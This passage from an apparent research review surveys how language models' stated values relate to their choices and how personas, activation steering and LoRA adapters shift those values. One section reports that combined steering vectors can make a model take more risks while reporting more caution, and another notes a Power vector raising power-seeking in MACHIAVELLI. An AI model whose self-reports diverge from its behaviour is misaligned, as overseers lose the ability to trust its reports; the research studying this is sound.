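Claude Sonnet 4 had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o mini but a lower F1 score, about 0.41. GPT-3.5 Turbo often chose actions that expressed values it had rejected, while Claude more often endorsed a value and then chose an action that conflicted with it.

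The raw match rates somewhat overstate how closely models' stated values correspond to their choices, because models agree with most values. If two unrelated sets of answers each agreed with 80 percent of the values, they would match in 68 percent of cases. The models matched more often than that, so their stated values carry information about their choices.

Some mismatches may come from how the actions are written. In one example, a model rejects social power at work in India but chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which is roughly what any manager does. In another, a model endorses loyalty but chooses to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagrees with them. The action is worded as the alternative to "unwavering support for them in every instance", which many loyal people would also refuse to give.

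*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested free-text advice instead of a choice between two options. GPT-4o answered 4,941 requests, and three other models answered a tenth of them. For each request, the model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a judge model recorded which values the text encouraged or discouraged. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement between the stated and recorded values, where random labels would score about 0.30.

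Reasoning in four steps before answering lowered the score for three of the models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned Stimulation, Power and Achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. But a short reply can hardly express ten values, and Rakshit and colleagues counted an unmentioned value as neutral, so some of the mismatch is probably due to brevity.

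### Choices in everyday dilemmas

Huang and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 questionnaire and their Reddit dilemmas to people as well as models, and analysed the answers of 47 Americans. Each model and participant had one value profile from the questionnaire and another from how often they chose the action associated with each value in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

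Neither figure is precise, because each correlation compares only ten pairs of scores. With ten independent points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The results therefore can't show that models are less consistent than people, or even that the models' questionnaire answers are related to their choices.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that spread is noise, since each person answered only a little over 100 dilemmas, but people presumably do differ more than the models did. Yet the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices.

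One explanation is that some actions are better advice than others. In one dilemma, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, without consulting the mother. She could use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the child's fun, or remind him of family traditions. The meeting is the sensible option for people with very different values. If many dilemmas are like this, the choices partly reflect which actions are reasonable. That would explain why models and people agree so closely on average, and why the choices are so weakly related to the questionnaire answers.

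Models' ignorance of the values cannot explain much of the gap. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to select the action that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. Their accuracy fell when they had to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell the most, by 3.9 percent on average and by 6.6 percent for the value Achievement. The researchers call this drop role-play resistance, but the models still usually chose the right action.

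### Reported and actual risk-taking

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on tasks where they had to act rather than give advice, such as a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward but also more risk of a loss. They compared general personality items, such as seeing oneself as cautious, with intentions about the task, such as intending to flip cards carefully.

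When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, which covered risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). General traits barely predicted behaviour. But in a shared conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and act to match them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the agreement collapsed for sycophancy and persisted only for some behaviours.

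*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that assigning a persona changed models' self-reports as intended but had little or no consistent effect on their behaviour. However, a questionnaire and a game are different prompts and may put a model in different internal states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore made the same internal change during both, using activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it processes text. If a single disposition towards risk shaped both self-reports and behaviour, adding a direction that represented it should change both.

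Like the Assistant Axis, most of these directions were differences between a model's average activations in two conditions. Some came from descriptions of risk-seeking and cautious people or of broader personality profiles, some from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, and some from the model's own riskier and safer choices. The researchers tested them on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played the card game and a balloon-pumping game, and filled in questionnaires about personality and risky activities. The researchers counted a direction as effective if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

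| Source of the direction | Effective on behaviour | Effective on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's traits | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

So making a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take more risks. The game instructions seem to affect both self-description and risk-taking, but one instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so a direction built from it may just favour large numbers. After the researchers removed the parts of these directions associated with quantities, task wording and similar cues, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained.

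The researchers also combined activation directions that change behaviour with ones that change self-reports. When they reversed the self-report part, behaviour and self-reports shifted in opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it take more risks while reporting more caution.

These results are good evidence that no single disposition produces both the reports and the behaviour. They also cast doubt on whether the models have a general disposition to take risks. Directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other, so they may represent little more than a way of playing the first game. Risk-taking is not one of Schwartz's ten values, although one of the PVQ-40's Stimulation portraits describes a person who likes to take risks. The results might not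 hold for Benevolence or Universalism, or for larger models.

### Whether the format explains the gap

A model's answers to a questionnaire and a dilemma can differ and both be valid, because the questionnaire is about its values in general and the dilemma is about what to do in a particular situation. Similarly, a person who loves adventure can sensibly advise a friend with three children not to quit a steady job.

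This objection applies strongly to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In the questionnaire, they tell the model to compare each portrait with its own "alignment directives", such as helpfulness, safety and neutrality, but in the conflicts they ask it what other people should do. A model might give a high rating to the portrait of someone who always follows rules because it has to follow its developers' rules, and a low rating to the portrait of a devout believer because it has no religion. Neither reason applies when it advises a family about their customs. This difference alone could explain the two largest changes they found from the questionnaire to the conflicts, a fall in Conformity and a rise in Tradition. The low priority of Conformity may still be partly real. *RobotValues*, a benchmark in which models choose between two actions for a household robot, also found lower default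 preferences for compliance and conformity.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format in *Mind the Gap*. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both by comparing pairs of values in the abstract and by choosing actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models. The correlation generally rose when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

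The correlation probably rose because the researchers left out neutral answers, so only clearer preferences counted. A dilemma can easily reverse a preference that appears only because the model has to choose, like GPT-4o's preferences between countries. But when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The rankings became unreliable because so few decisive choices remained.

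Differences in format can't easily explain all the mismatches. Shen and colleagues kept the value, country and topic the same, and Rakshit and colleagues asked for stated values and advice about the same request. The steering experiment went further by making the same internal change during both measurements. But even in these studies, rating a value was a different task from choosing or writing something.

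It therefore seems best to treat each measure as valid for its own purpose. A questionnaire shows how a model describes its priorities, and a set of conflicts shows what it recommends in similar conflicts. Neither should replace a test of the behaviour that a researcher wants to predict. For example, the Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* found that rankings based on conflicts only sometimes predicted models' behaviour on new questions.

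### The same gap in people

People do not always act on their stated values either, so a gap between a model's stated values and its behaviour need not be a defect. Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between intentions and behaviour in models, which looks similar to the correlation of about 0.47 they cite for humans. They also cite human correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours, which are rarely above 0.20.

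However, these correlations measure different things. The human correlations show that people who state a stronger intention than others are more likely to act on it. The model correlations come from running the same model many times with different settings and prompts. They show whether a change that strengthens the model's stated intention also changes its behaviour, not whether models that state stronger intentions than other models act on them more.

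The gap between stated values and choices probably also has different causes in people and in models, even if it is the same size. Someone who values their health may skip a run because they are tired or it is raining, but a model choosing between two written actions faces neither obstacle.

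## Assigning values through instructions and personas

The simplest way to set a model's values is to tell it what to value or who to be. Researchers call a model steerable if such an intervention moves its expressed values as intended, which can refer to the direction of the change, its size, or its selectivity. Suppose a researcher wants a model playing Gandalf to care somewhat more about Power and otherwise stay the same. The direction is right if the character's Power score rises, and the size is right if it rises by the amount the researcher wanted. The change is selective if everything else stays the same. Researchers who check only direction could call the model steerable even if Power rose far too much and the character's other values changed too.

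### Errors of degree and side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate errors of degree from side effects. They asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal or harder to read. They treat the original text, the request and the result as points in a space whose dimensions are formality, reading difficulty, length and variety of vocabulary. The error is the gap between the request and the result, and they split it in two:

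miscalibration = part of the error along the requested change ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = part of the error at right angles to the requested change ÷ size of the actual change

The same formulas work for values. Suppose an instruction is meant to raise Power by 2 points without changing Universalism, but Power rises by 1 point and Universalism falls by 1. Miscalibration is then 1/2. The actual change has a size of √2, so the side-effect score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

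In the rewriting experiment, larger models came closer to the requested degree of change but still changed things they weren't asked to change. Miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The lowest median side-effect score, from Llama 3.3 70B, was still 0.72. Adding an instruction not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but took much more computation.

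Researchers first have to decide what should stay fixed when they assign a value to a model, because adjacent values on Schwartz's circle tend to change together, as they did when Rozen and colleagues anchored models on one value. Political opinions can change too. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values made models agree more with conservative political statements than prompts for the opposite values did, which matches research on people. These changes are desirable when simulating a person, but in an experiment on the effect of Tradition alone, a simultaneous change in Security or political opinion is a side effect that could produce the result.

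### Getting the direction right

When given a role, current models rarely shift the values they express in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues had ten models respond to a set of value conflicts, both without a role and as each of two stakeholders. In a dispute over a dam that would harm countries downstream, the stakeholders are a national strategist and an environmentalist. A model's Power score should be highest when it plays the strategist, lower when it has no role, and lowest when it plays the environmentalist.

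The scores followed this order strictly in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Of the other seven, four were ties and three were reversals of at most 0.17 points. Four of the seven involved Universalism, on which the models already scored high without a role and so had little room to rise.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by "a single supreme principle" and gave the name and definition of a value. The named value ranked first in all 20 tests. In two of them it had already ranked first without the instruction, but Power rose to first from ninth place in one model and tenth in the other.

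These tests are easy because the instructions nearly state what the judge will score. The prompt describes the strategist as "focused on maximizing state power", so a model only has to understand the role to score high on Power. In a smaller comparison, even the base version of Qwen2.5-32B generally produced the expected order.

The tests also don't measure most side effects. The judge scored each reply only on the two values in conflict, so the scores would not show whether the strategist also became more devoted to Tradition.

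### How far the values move

The same roles moved different models by very different amounts. The scores below are centred on each model's average over all the conflicts.

| Model | Power without a role | Power in a role that favours it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −1.66 | −0.59 | +1.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.95 | −0.42 | +1.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.67 | +0.70 | +2.37 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −1.77 | +0.63 | +2.40 |
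| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −1.41 | +2.42 | +3.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −1.61 | +2.42 | +4.03 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored below its own average on Power even in roles that favour it. A researcher who replaced Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol would get a strategist who values power much less, from the same instructions. Neither model is necessarily wrong, since the prompt does not specify how much the strategist wants power.

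*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can express each value at a requested intensity. It counts a model as steerable only if the intensity measured in its reply is close to the one requested. This requires a reliable scale, and ratings by language models were unreliable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed 48 percent of the time on whether a text supported or opposed a value.

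Kim and colleagues therefore have models compare texts in pairs, and estimate an intensity θ for each text from the results:

P(text i expresses the value more than text j) = e^θi ÷ (e^θi + e^θj)

Each reply is scored by comparing it with texts whose intensities have already been estimated. This lowered disagreement over sign to 29 percent, which is still high enough to make small differences in degree hard to measure. Across ten models, expressed intensity responded asymmetrically to requested intensity, and strong targets tended to dominate.

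A moderately strong prompt may also fail to produce an intermediate value score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues fitted curves to their models' value scores at different levels of situational pressure and concluded that the scores do not consistently rise or fall as pressure increases. The curvature alone does not establish this, because a curve can bend and still rise throughout. But it is a good reason not to assume that half the pressure has half the effect.

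The single-principle instruction is even less informative about moderate profiles, because it describes someone with an extreme commitment to one principle. *Teaching Values to Machines* cites a study of people in which up to 53 percent had no single dominant value. Its prompts, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", describe only people who do have one. To simulate a population, the researchers combined answers from ten such prompts in several proportions. For six of the seven models, the correlations between values were closest to the human ones when 53 percent of the simulated people had no value prompt. Average similarity was then 82.8 out of 100, compared with 79.4 when the ten prompts had equal weight.

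When the aim is to reproduce correlations across a population, a model's default profile may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for people without a dominant value, even if it does not resemble any of them individually.

More detail about a person's values doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers also replaced the named value with a completed PVQ-40 questionnaire, from which a model could infer a full value profile. The resulting links between values and behaviours, such as donating to charity, correlated with the human ones at only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.59 when the prompt named the value. Some models used the completed questionnaire, but naming the value was more reliable.

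### The neutrality gap

People without a dominant value have no strong leaning on many things, and this is hard to convey to a model. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether changing one attribute of a simulated user also changes choices it should not affect. In its main example, a user who likes or dislikes risk must choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price, fit and grip.

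They compared three versions of the persona. The unspecified version gives only the user's attitude to risk. The directional version adds a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes." The neutral version adds that the user "has no consistent leaning in color saturation". In each version, they switched the user from risk-seeking to cautious and compared the model's probabilities for the two cases. They measured the change with the total variation distance:

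TV = ½ × sum over the options of | P(option, risk-seeking user) − P(option, cautious user) |

Suppose the model chooses the vivid case with probability 0.70 for the risk-seeking user and 0.40 for the cautious one, and therefore the muted case with probability 0.30 and 0.60. Each option's probability differs by 0.30 between the two users, and the distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.30. Ren and colleagues count any distance above 0.15 as a shift, so this model fails.

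A neutral user does not have to choose each colour half the time. The model could pick tangerine with a probability of 0.70 for everyone and still pass, because the distance would be 0. The researchers also checked that the persona still changed decisions about risk, such as whether to take on a region with variable or stable sales, because a model could otherwise pass by ignoring the persona.

In the unspecified version, all eight commercial and open models accessed through online services, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed unrelated everyday choices depending on the user's attitude to risk. This doesn't break any instruction, since the prompt leaves the user's taste open. The directional and neutral versions used five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and 477 test worlds, each combining a question with rules under which the changed attribute should not affect the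 answer.

With stated neutrality, 37.7 to 76.3 percent of the worlds shifted, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.6 percent with a stated preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap.

The 477 worlds reuse only 40 question texts, which limits their variety. But the gap was just as clear on 160 newly written questions, where 51 to 81 percent shifted under stated neutrality. With a stated preference, no model shifted in more than 1 of 320 comparisons.

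In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where a world shifted in both the unspecified and the neutral version, it shifted the same way in both. Saying that the user has no preference therefore leaves the model's original association largely in place.

Changing the user's time preference also shifted most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts. Neither layout is bolder, so models matching bold people with bold colours can't fully explain the effect. The effect also depends on the model and the attributes. For equally saturated red and blue, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B hardly shifted, while Gemma-2-27B shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions.

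An adventurous person with no particular taste in colour might still choose the tangerine case. Ren and colleagues cannot rule this out because they have no human choices for comparison. They judge the model by whether it does what the prompt specifies. This standard matters most in experiments, where the researcher needs to know which attribute caused a result.

They show the consequence with 60 investment decisions between a volatile fund and a stable one. The persona was neutral about colour, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. The estimated effect of the user's attitude to risk is

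effect = P(volatile fund, risk-seeking user) − P(volatile fund, cautious user)

The average effect across five models was 0.950 when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one. It fell to 0.695 when the researchers swapped the colours, an irrelevant change that lowered the estimate by 25.5 percentage points. This average gap came from three models, while the other two had gaps near zero or slightly negative.

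Comprehension questions would not have revealed the problem. The models identified the more volatile fund 99 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B also correctly reported that the user was neutral about colour at least 97 percent of the time, yet both had large gaps. Showing each colour arrangement equally often cancels the imbalance on average, but in four of the five models the estimated effect was still more than 10 percent lower than without colours.

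### Where the unwanted influence enters

Ren and colleagues traced the shifts through the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes, and separate vectors carry the content. The researchers blocked attention between chosen parts of the prompt to test which connections the shifts depended on.

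The description of the user's attitude to risk could affect the colour choice indirectly, by changing how the model processes the sentence about neutrality, or directly, if the model uses it when comparing the options. Blocking the indirect route did not reliably help, and the average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Blocking the direct route reduced the shifts by 72 to 88 percent, and the models still reported the user's neutrality correctly. So the models seem to register that the user is neutral but still use the user's attitude to risk when choosing.

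To find out why a stated preference works better, the researchers copied parts of the model's processing of the directional prompt into its processing of the neutral one. Copying only the attention weights had small and inconsistent effects, but copying the content cut the shifts by 87 to 99 percent. A stated preference for muted colours therefore seems to work by outweighing the influence of risk, which still affects the choice. A neutral statement favours neither option, so it cannot outweigh that influence.

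Blocking the direct route is not a practical remedy, because the model needs the same route to make decisions about risk. Blocking the 20 percent of attention heads (the separate units that perform attention) that contributed most reduced the average distance to 0.10, but left only 52 percent of the persona's intended effect. Blocking all the heads left 3 percent of the effect.

Rewording the neutral statement, limiting the scope of the risk preference and forbidding the model to infer anything else from it did not solve the problem either. With long life stories added, 40.5 to 71.1 percent of the worlds still shifted. Adding an ordinary default preference stabilised most choices, but it also meant the user was no longer neutral.

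A preference stated in the prompt can affect unrelated choices. When the prompt said the user preferred one of two options in an unrelated choice, Qwen3-32B kept only 82 percent of the persona's intended effect, while a preference for the other option left the effect intact. On the newly written questions, a preference for muted colours also made models less willing to take on the region with variable sales.

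These experiments concern risk, time, colour, sound and layout rather than Schwartz's ten values, and the neutrality results come mainly from mid-sized open models. But nothing in the mechanism is specific to colours. If a persona describes someone who cares about Tradition and has no strong view on Power, a model may well answer a question about Power based on what the persona says about Tradition.

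### Naming a value and naming a group

Many personas list a person's age, sex, ethnic group or religion but not their values, which the model has to infer. How much these facts should change the model's answers depends on how well they predict the values of real people.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The information recorded about these people, mostly demographic, explained at most 10.6 percent of the variance in their judgements. In a 2012 US election survey, respondents' characteristics explained 72 percent of the variance in presidential votes, but those characteristics included political attitudes and behaviour, which are much more closely related to voting than age or sex is.

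They then had language models answer questions from the election survey in the role of 600 of its respondents, using 42 combinations of question and persona information. For each combination, they fitted a linear regression to the real answers to measure how much of the variance the persona information could explain. Answers from a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, one of the best models, explained about 81 percent as much variance as the regression did. If the regression explained half the variance, for example, the model's answers would explain about 40 percent. Where the regression explained less than 10 percent, the models' answers often explained none.

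If a prompt tells a model to express a particular value and its answers barely change, the instruction has usually failed. But when the prompt assigns a persona from a particular group, such as an age group, a small change may be accurate, and a large one may exaggerate how much members of that group differ from everyone else.

Those models are now old, but newer ones can still exaggerate. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with personas from 15 combinations of gender and ethnic group. They introduced each persona in nine ways, pairing each of three prompt formats with each of three ways to indicate the group. The prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or presented the facts as answers in an interview. It stated the group in plain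 words, listed it as a category, or hinted at it with a name such as Ms. Garcia.

In one task, the models wrote self-descriptions. Those for Black personas often included words like "resilience", and those for non-white personas in general often included "heritage" and "culture". Mentioning an ethnic group also had the side effect of changing the language of some replies. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic man or woman, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions in another language. When it received the same information in interview form, it wrote all of them in English.

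Names and the interview format reduced stereotyped wording in all five models. Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format. They consider names useful but risky because models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to mean that the person lived in France.

In another task, the models answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys, and the researchers measured how far the distribution of their answers was from the real group's. OLMo-2-7B came closest, with an average distance of 0.13. The interview format improved its results slightly if the prompt also stated the group explicitly. Names brought no such improvement. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers, which had a distance of 0.25.

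Llama did poorly because it overstated how much members of a group agree. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88 percent of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999. If 60 percent of a group favours a policy, a model that always answers in favour matches the majority but leaves out the other 40 percent. The researchers did not vary the order of the answer options, so some of the distance may also come from a tendency to choose options in certain positions.

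### How this fits with persistent defaults

Roles reliably change the values that models express, but Lee and colleagues found that answers about harm and fairness barely change across hundreds of random personas. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues gave models lists of demographic facts, which may predict little about whether a person objects to cruelty. Zhang and colleagues gave them roles that favour one of the conflicting values, so the model does not have to infer which one to favour.

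A role can also move a value in the right direction but leave it close to the model's default. Averaged over the ten models, Security was the only value that stayed above zero in roles that opposed it, such as a civil-rights activist arguing against surveillance. In those roles, GPT-5.6 Sol's Security score fell only from 1.98 to 1.65, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 1.75 to −0.35. Both count as successes when researchers check only the order of the scores, even though GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its default priority on Security.

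When a short persona does not state a preference, the model's choice seems to depend partly on its default and partly on what it associates with the attributes the persona does mention. The neutrality gap shows that the default is not the only influence, since the risk-seeking and the cautious user would otherwise get the same phone case. A researcher could override both influences by stating a preference on every point that matters to the experiment, but this would give opinions to simulated people who were supposed to have none.

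## Changing values through activations and training

A value instruction is only one part of a model's context, and its effect can fade as the conversation goes on. Kim and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B either to value benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. In both cases, the answers drifted towards neutral. Researchers can also steer a model's activations or train its weights. Both methods act on every reply, whatever the earlier conversation contains, but they require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

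### Building a value vector

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates the activations of every token. To find a direction for a value such as Power, researchers collect many replies, sort them by whether they express Power, and compare the average activations at one layer:

v = average activation of replies that express the value − average activation of replies that do not

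The result, v, is a value vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activation a of every token at that layer:

a' = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α steers away from the value. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the activations average (3, 1) for replies that express Power and (1, 2) for the others, then v is (2, −1). With α at 0.5, steering changes an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

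The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of replies have in common, such as English grammar, but any differences besides the value remain in the vector. If the replies that express Power also tend to be blunter, the vector will make the model blunter too.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, one unprompted and one prompted, using 26,334 messages that people had sent to chatbots. They generated replies with an empty system prompt for the unprompted vector, and with one of 500 system prompts with an instruction to prioritise the value for the prompted vector. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify which replies expressed the value.

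Each vector was tested by steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a value and measuring how much the model's questionnaire score for that value rose on the six-point scale. The figures below are averages over the ten values. All the vectors came from English text.

| Questionnaire language | Unprompted vector | Prompted vector | Unprompted, overlap removed | Prompted, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
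| English | +1.86 | +2.44 | +0.23 | +1.31 |
| Chinese | +1.37 | +1.49 | +0.56 | +0.99 |
| Spanish | +2.13 | +2.71 | +0.87 | +1.96 |
| French | +2.05 | +2.46 | +1.28 | +1.89 |
| Korean | +1.29 | +1.95 | −0.58 | +1.96 |

The gains in other languages show that the vectors do more than make certain English words more likely. Steering also affected choices in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, where the Power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations and the Benevolence vector reduced both. In the steering experiment on risk-taking, by contrast, directions built from descriptions of people changed self-reports but not behaviour. Han and colleagues built their vectors from replies to ordinary requests, which may be why steering with them also changed behaviour.

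Stronger steering raised the questionnaire scores further, but it also damaged the model's general ability. Han and colleagues therefore chose the highest steering strength α that lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by less than 5 points. This was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anyone who needs to keep more of the model's general ability would have to accept a smaller change in values.

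The questionnaire gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used the questionnaire to choose the layer and the strength. When the model answered the same items in free text and GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 10, the English gains were only 1.03 and 1.12 points, or about 10 and 11 percent of the scale's range, compared with 37 and 49 percent on the questionnaire. A simulated person's conversation may therefore change much less than their questionnaire answers.

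### What the two kinds of vector share

To find out whether unprompted and prompted values work in the same way inside the model, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other:

remaining part of u = u − (u·p ÷ p·p) × p

Here u is the unprompted vector and p is the prompted one. Swapping them gives the remaining part of p. For example, if u is (2, 1) and p is (4, 0), the overlap is (2, 0) and the remaining part of u is (0, 1).

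The last two columns of the table show the effect of these remaining parts. In English, the unprompted vector kept only 12 percent of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted one kept 54 percent. So most of what raises questionnaire scores in the unprompted vector is also in the prompted one, which has an additional part that raises them. In free text, however, both kinds kept about half their effect on average, so this additional part may have more to do with answering questionnaires than with expressing values in general.

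The difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors partly reflects a general tendency to follow instructions. This difference pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Steering along the average of the ten differences also made models better at following an instruction unrelated to values, about marking gender in translations.

The overlap seems to represent the values themselves. For each value, the researchers calculated the main direction that its two vectors shared, then placed the ten shared directions on a flat map. Values from the same region of Schwartz's circle clustered together. The map captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the directions, and the positions of the four regions matched the theoretical circle fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). The ten individual values also matched it better than chance. The differences between prompted and unprompted vectors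 did not form a circle.

Even without a diagram of Schwartz's theory in the test, the model could have learned the circle from its training texts, which must describe many people who pursue several compatible goals at once. The circle is evidence that the model represents how values relate to one another, but not that it holds those values.

The two kinds of vector also produce different writing. When used to steer towards Achievement, the prompted vector often produced the words "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the unprompted one produced "work", "project" and "high". Replies steered with unprompted vectors were more varied overall. This makes unprompted vectors attractive for simulating people, since someone who cares about success doesn't usually keep using the word. Prompted vectors are somewhat stronger, but partly because they make the model more compliant.

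### Persona vectors and a weaker result

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which steer a model in the same way but correspond to character traits instead of values. The two methods produce related directions. Han and colleagues' Benevolence vectors were more similar to the persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness than their Power vectors were.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues adapted persona vectors to values by replacing the trait definitions and prompts with definitions of Schwartz's values. They steered Qwen3 32B at strengths from −10 to 10 and reported the largest effect in each direction. Some values shifted, but they judged the control limited. They also trained a small network to convert a value's representation directly into adjustments inside the model, but its effect was weak too. Prompting alone worked better, with Qwen3 32B reliably expressing a value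 more when asked to and moderately less when asked to reject it.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues scored free-text replies by comparing them with texts of known intensity, and Han and colleagues' gains were also modest in free text. The studies used different models and built their vectors from different material. Vectors built from thousands of replies to real messages may capture a value better than those built from a definition and a set of prompts. The strengths are not comparable, because the effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector. Applying both kinds of vector to the same model and scoring the replies in the same way would show which of these differences matters.

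### Training an adapter for each value

Training can make a model favour a value without adding anything to its activations during use. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. In LoRA, a common method, the adapter for a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-16 adapter has 131,072. Researchers can train a separate adapter for each value and load whichever one they need.

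Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, trained one adapter for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method needs pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one not. For an adapter that favours Tradition, the preferred response expresses Tradition and the other does not. Training then reduces

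loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(other) ÷ P₀(other))])

P is the probability that the model with the adapter gives to a response, and P₀ is the probability without it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Before training, P equals P₀, so the term in square brackets is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other response, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

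Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained each adapter on about 137 pairs. The first adapters gave very short advice that ignored the difficulties of the user's situation, because the responses in the pairs were short. They had GPT-4o expand the responses and retrained the adapters. Training on a value can therefore also teach the model the style of the examples, and it sometimes changes behaviour that seems unrelated to the examples.

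### Matching advice to 152 people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model's advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking. They had 959 people from a nationally representative US sample complete a 57-item values questionnaire, then chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each possible top value. They also wrote 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. In one, the organiser of a town festival must decide whether to allow a wingfoil show beside a seagrass restoration site.

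Few situations involve all 19 values, so a rule selects two for each combination of user and question:

s = u × r

Here u is the user's centred score for a value, and r is a language model's judgement of whether the value is irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to the question. The two values with the highest s become the targets. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion abroad, which would mean leaving an ill parent and the family business:

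| Value | User's score u | Relevance r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Achievement | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Protecting nature | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring for close others | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Dominance | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The targets are Achievement and Caring, even though Stimulation is the user's highest value overall. When the researchers used a prompt, it also listed as lower priorities up to two relevant values that the user ranked below average, in this case Dominance and Tradition.

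The rule has a flaw if applied literally, because an irrelevant value always scores 0, which is higher than the score of any relevant value the user ranks below average. A user who asks about a promotion and ranks every relevant value below average could get advice aimed at protecting nature.

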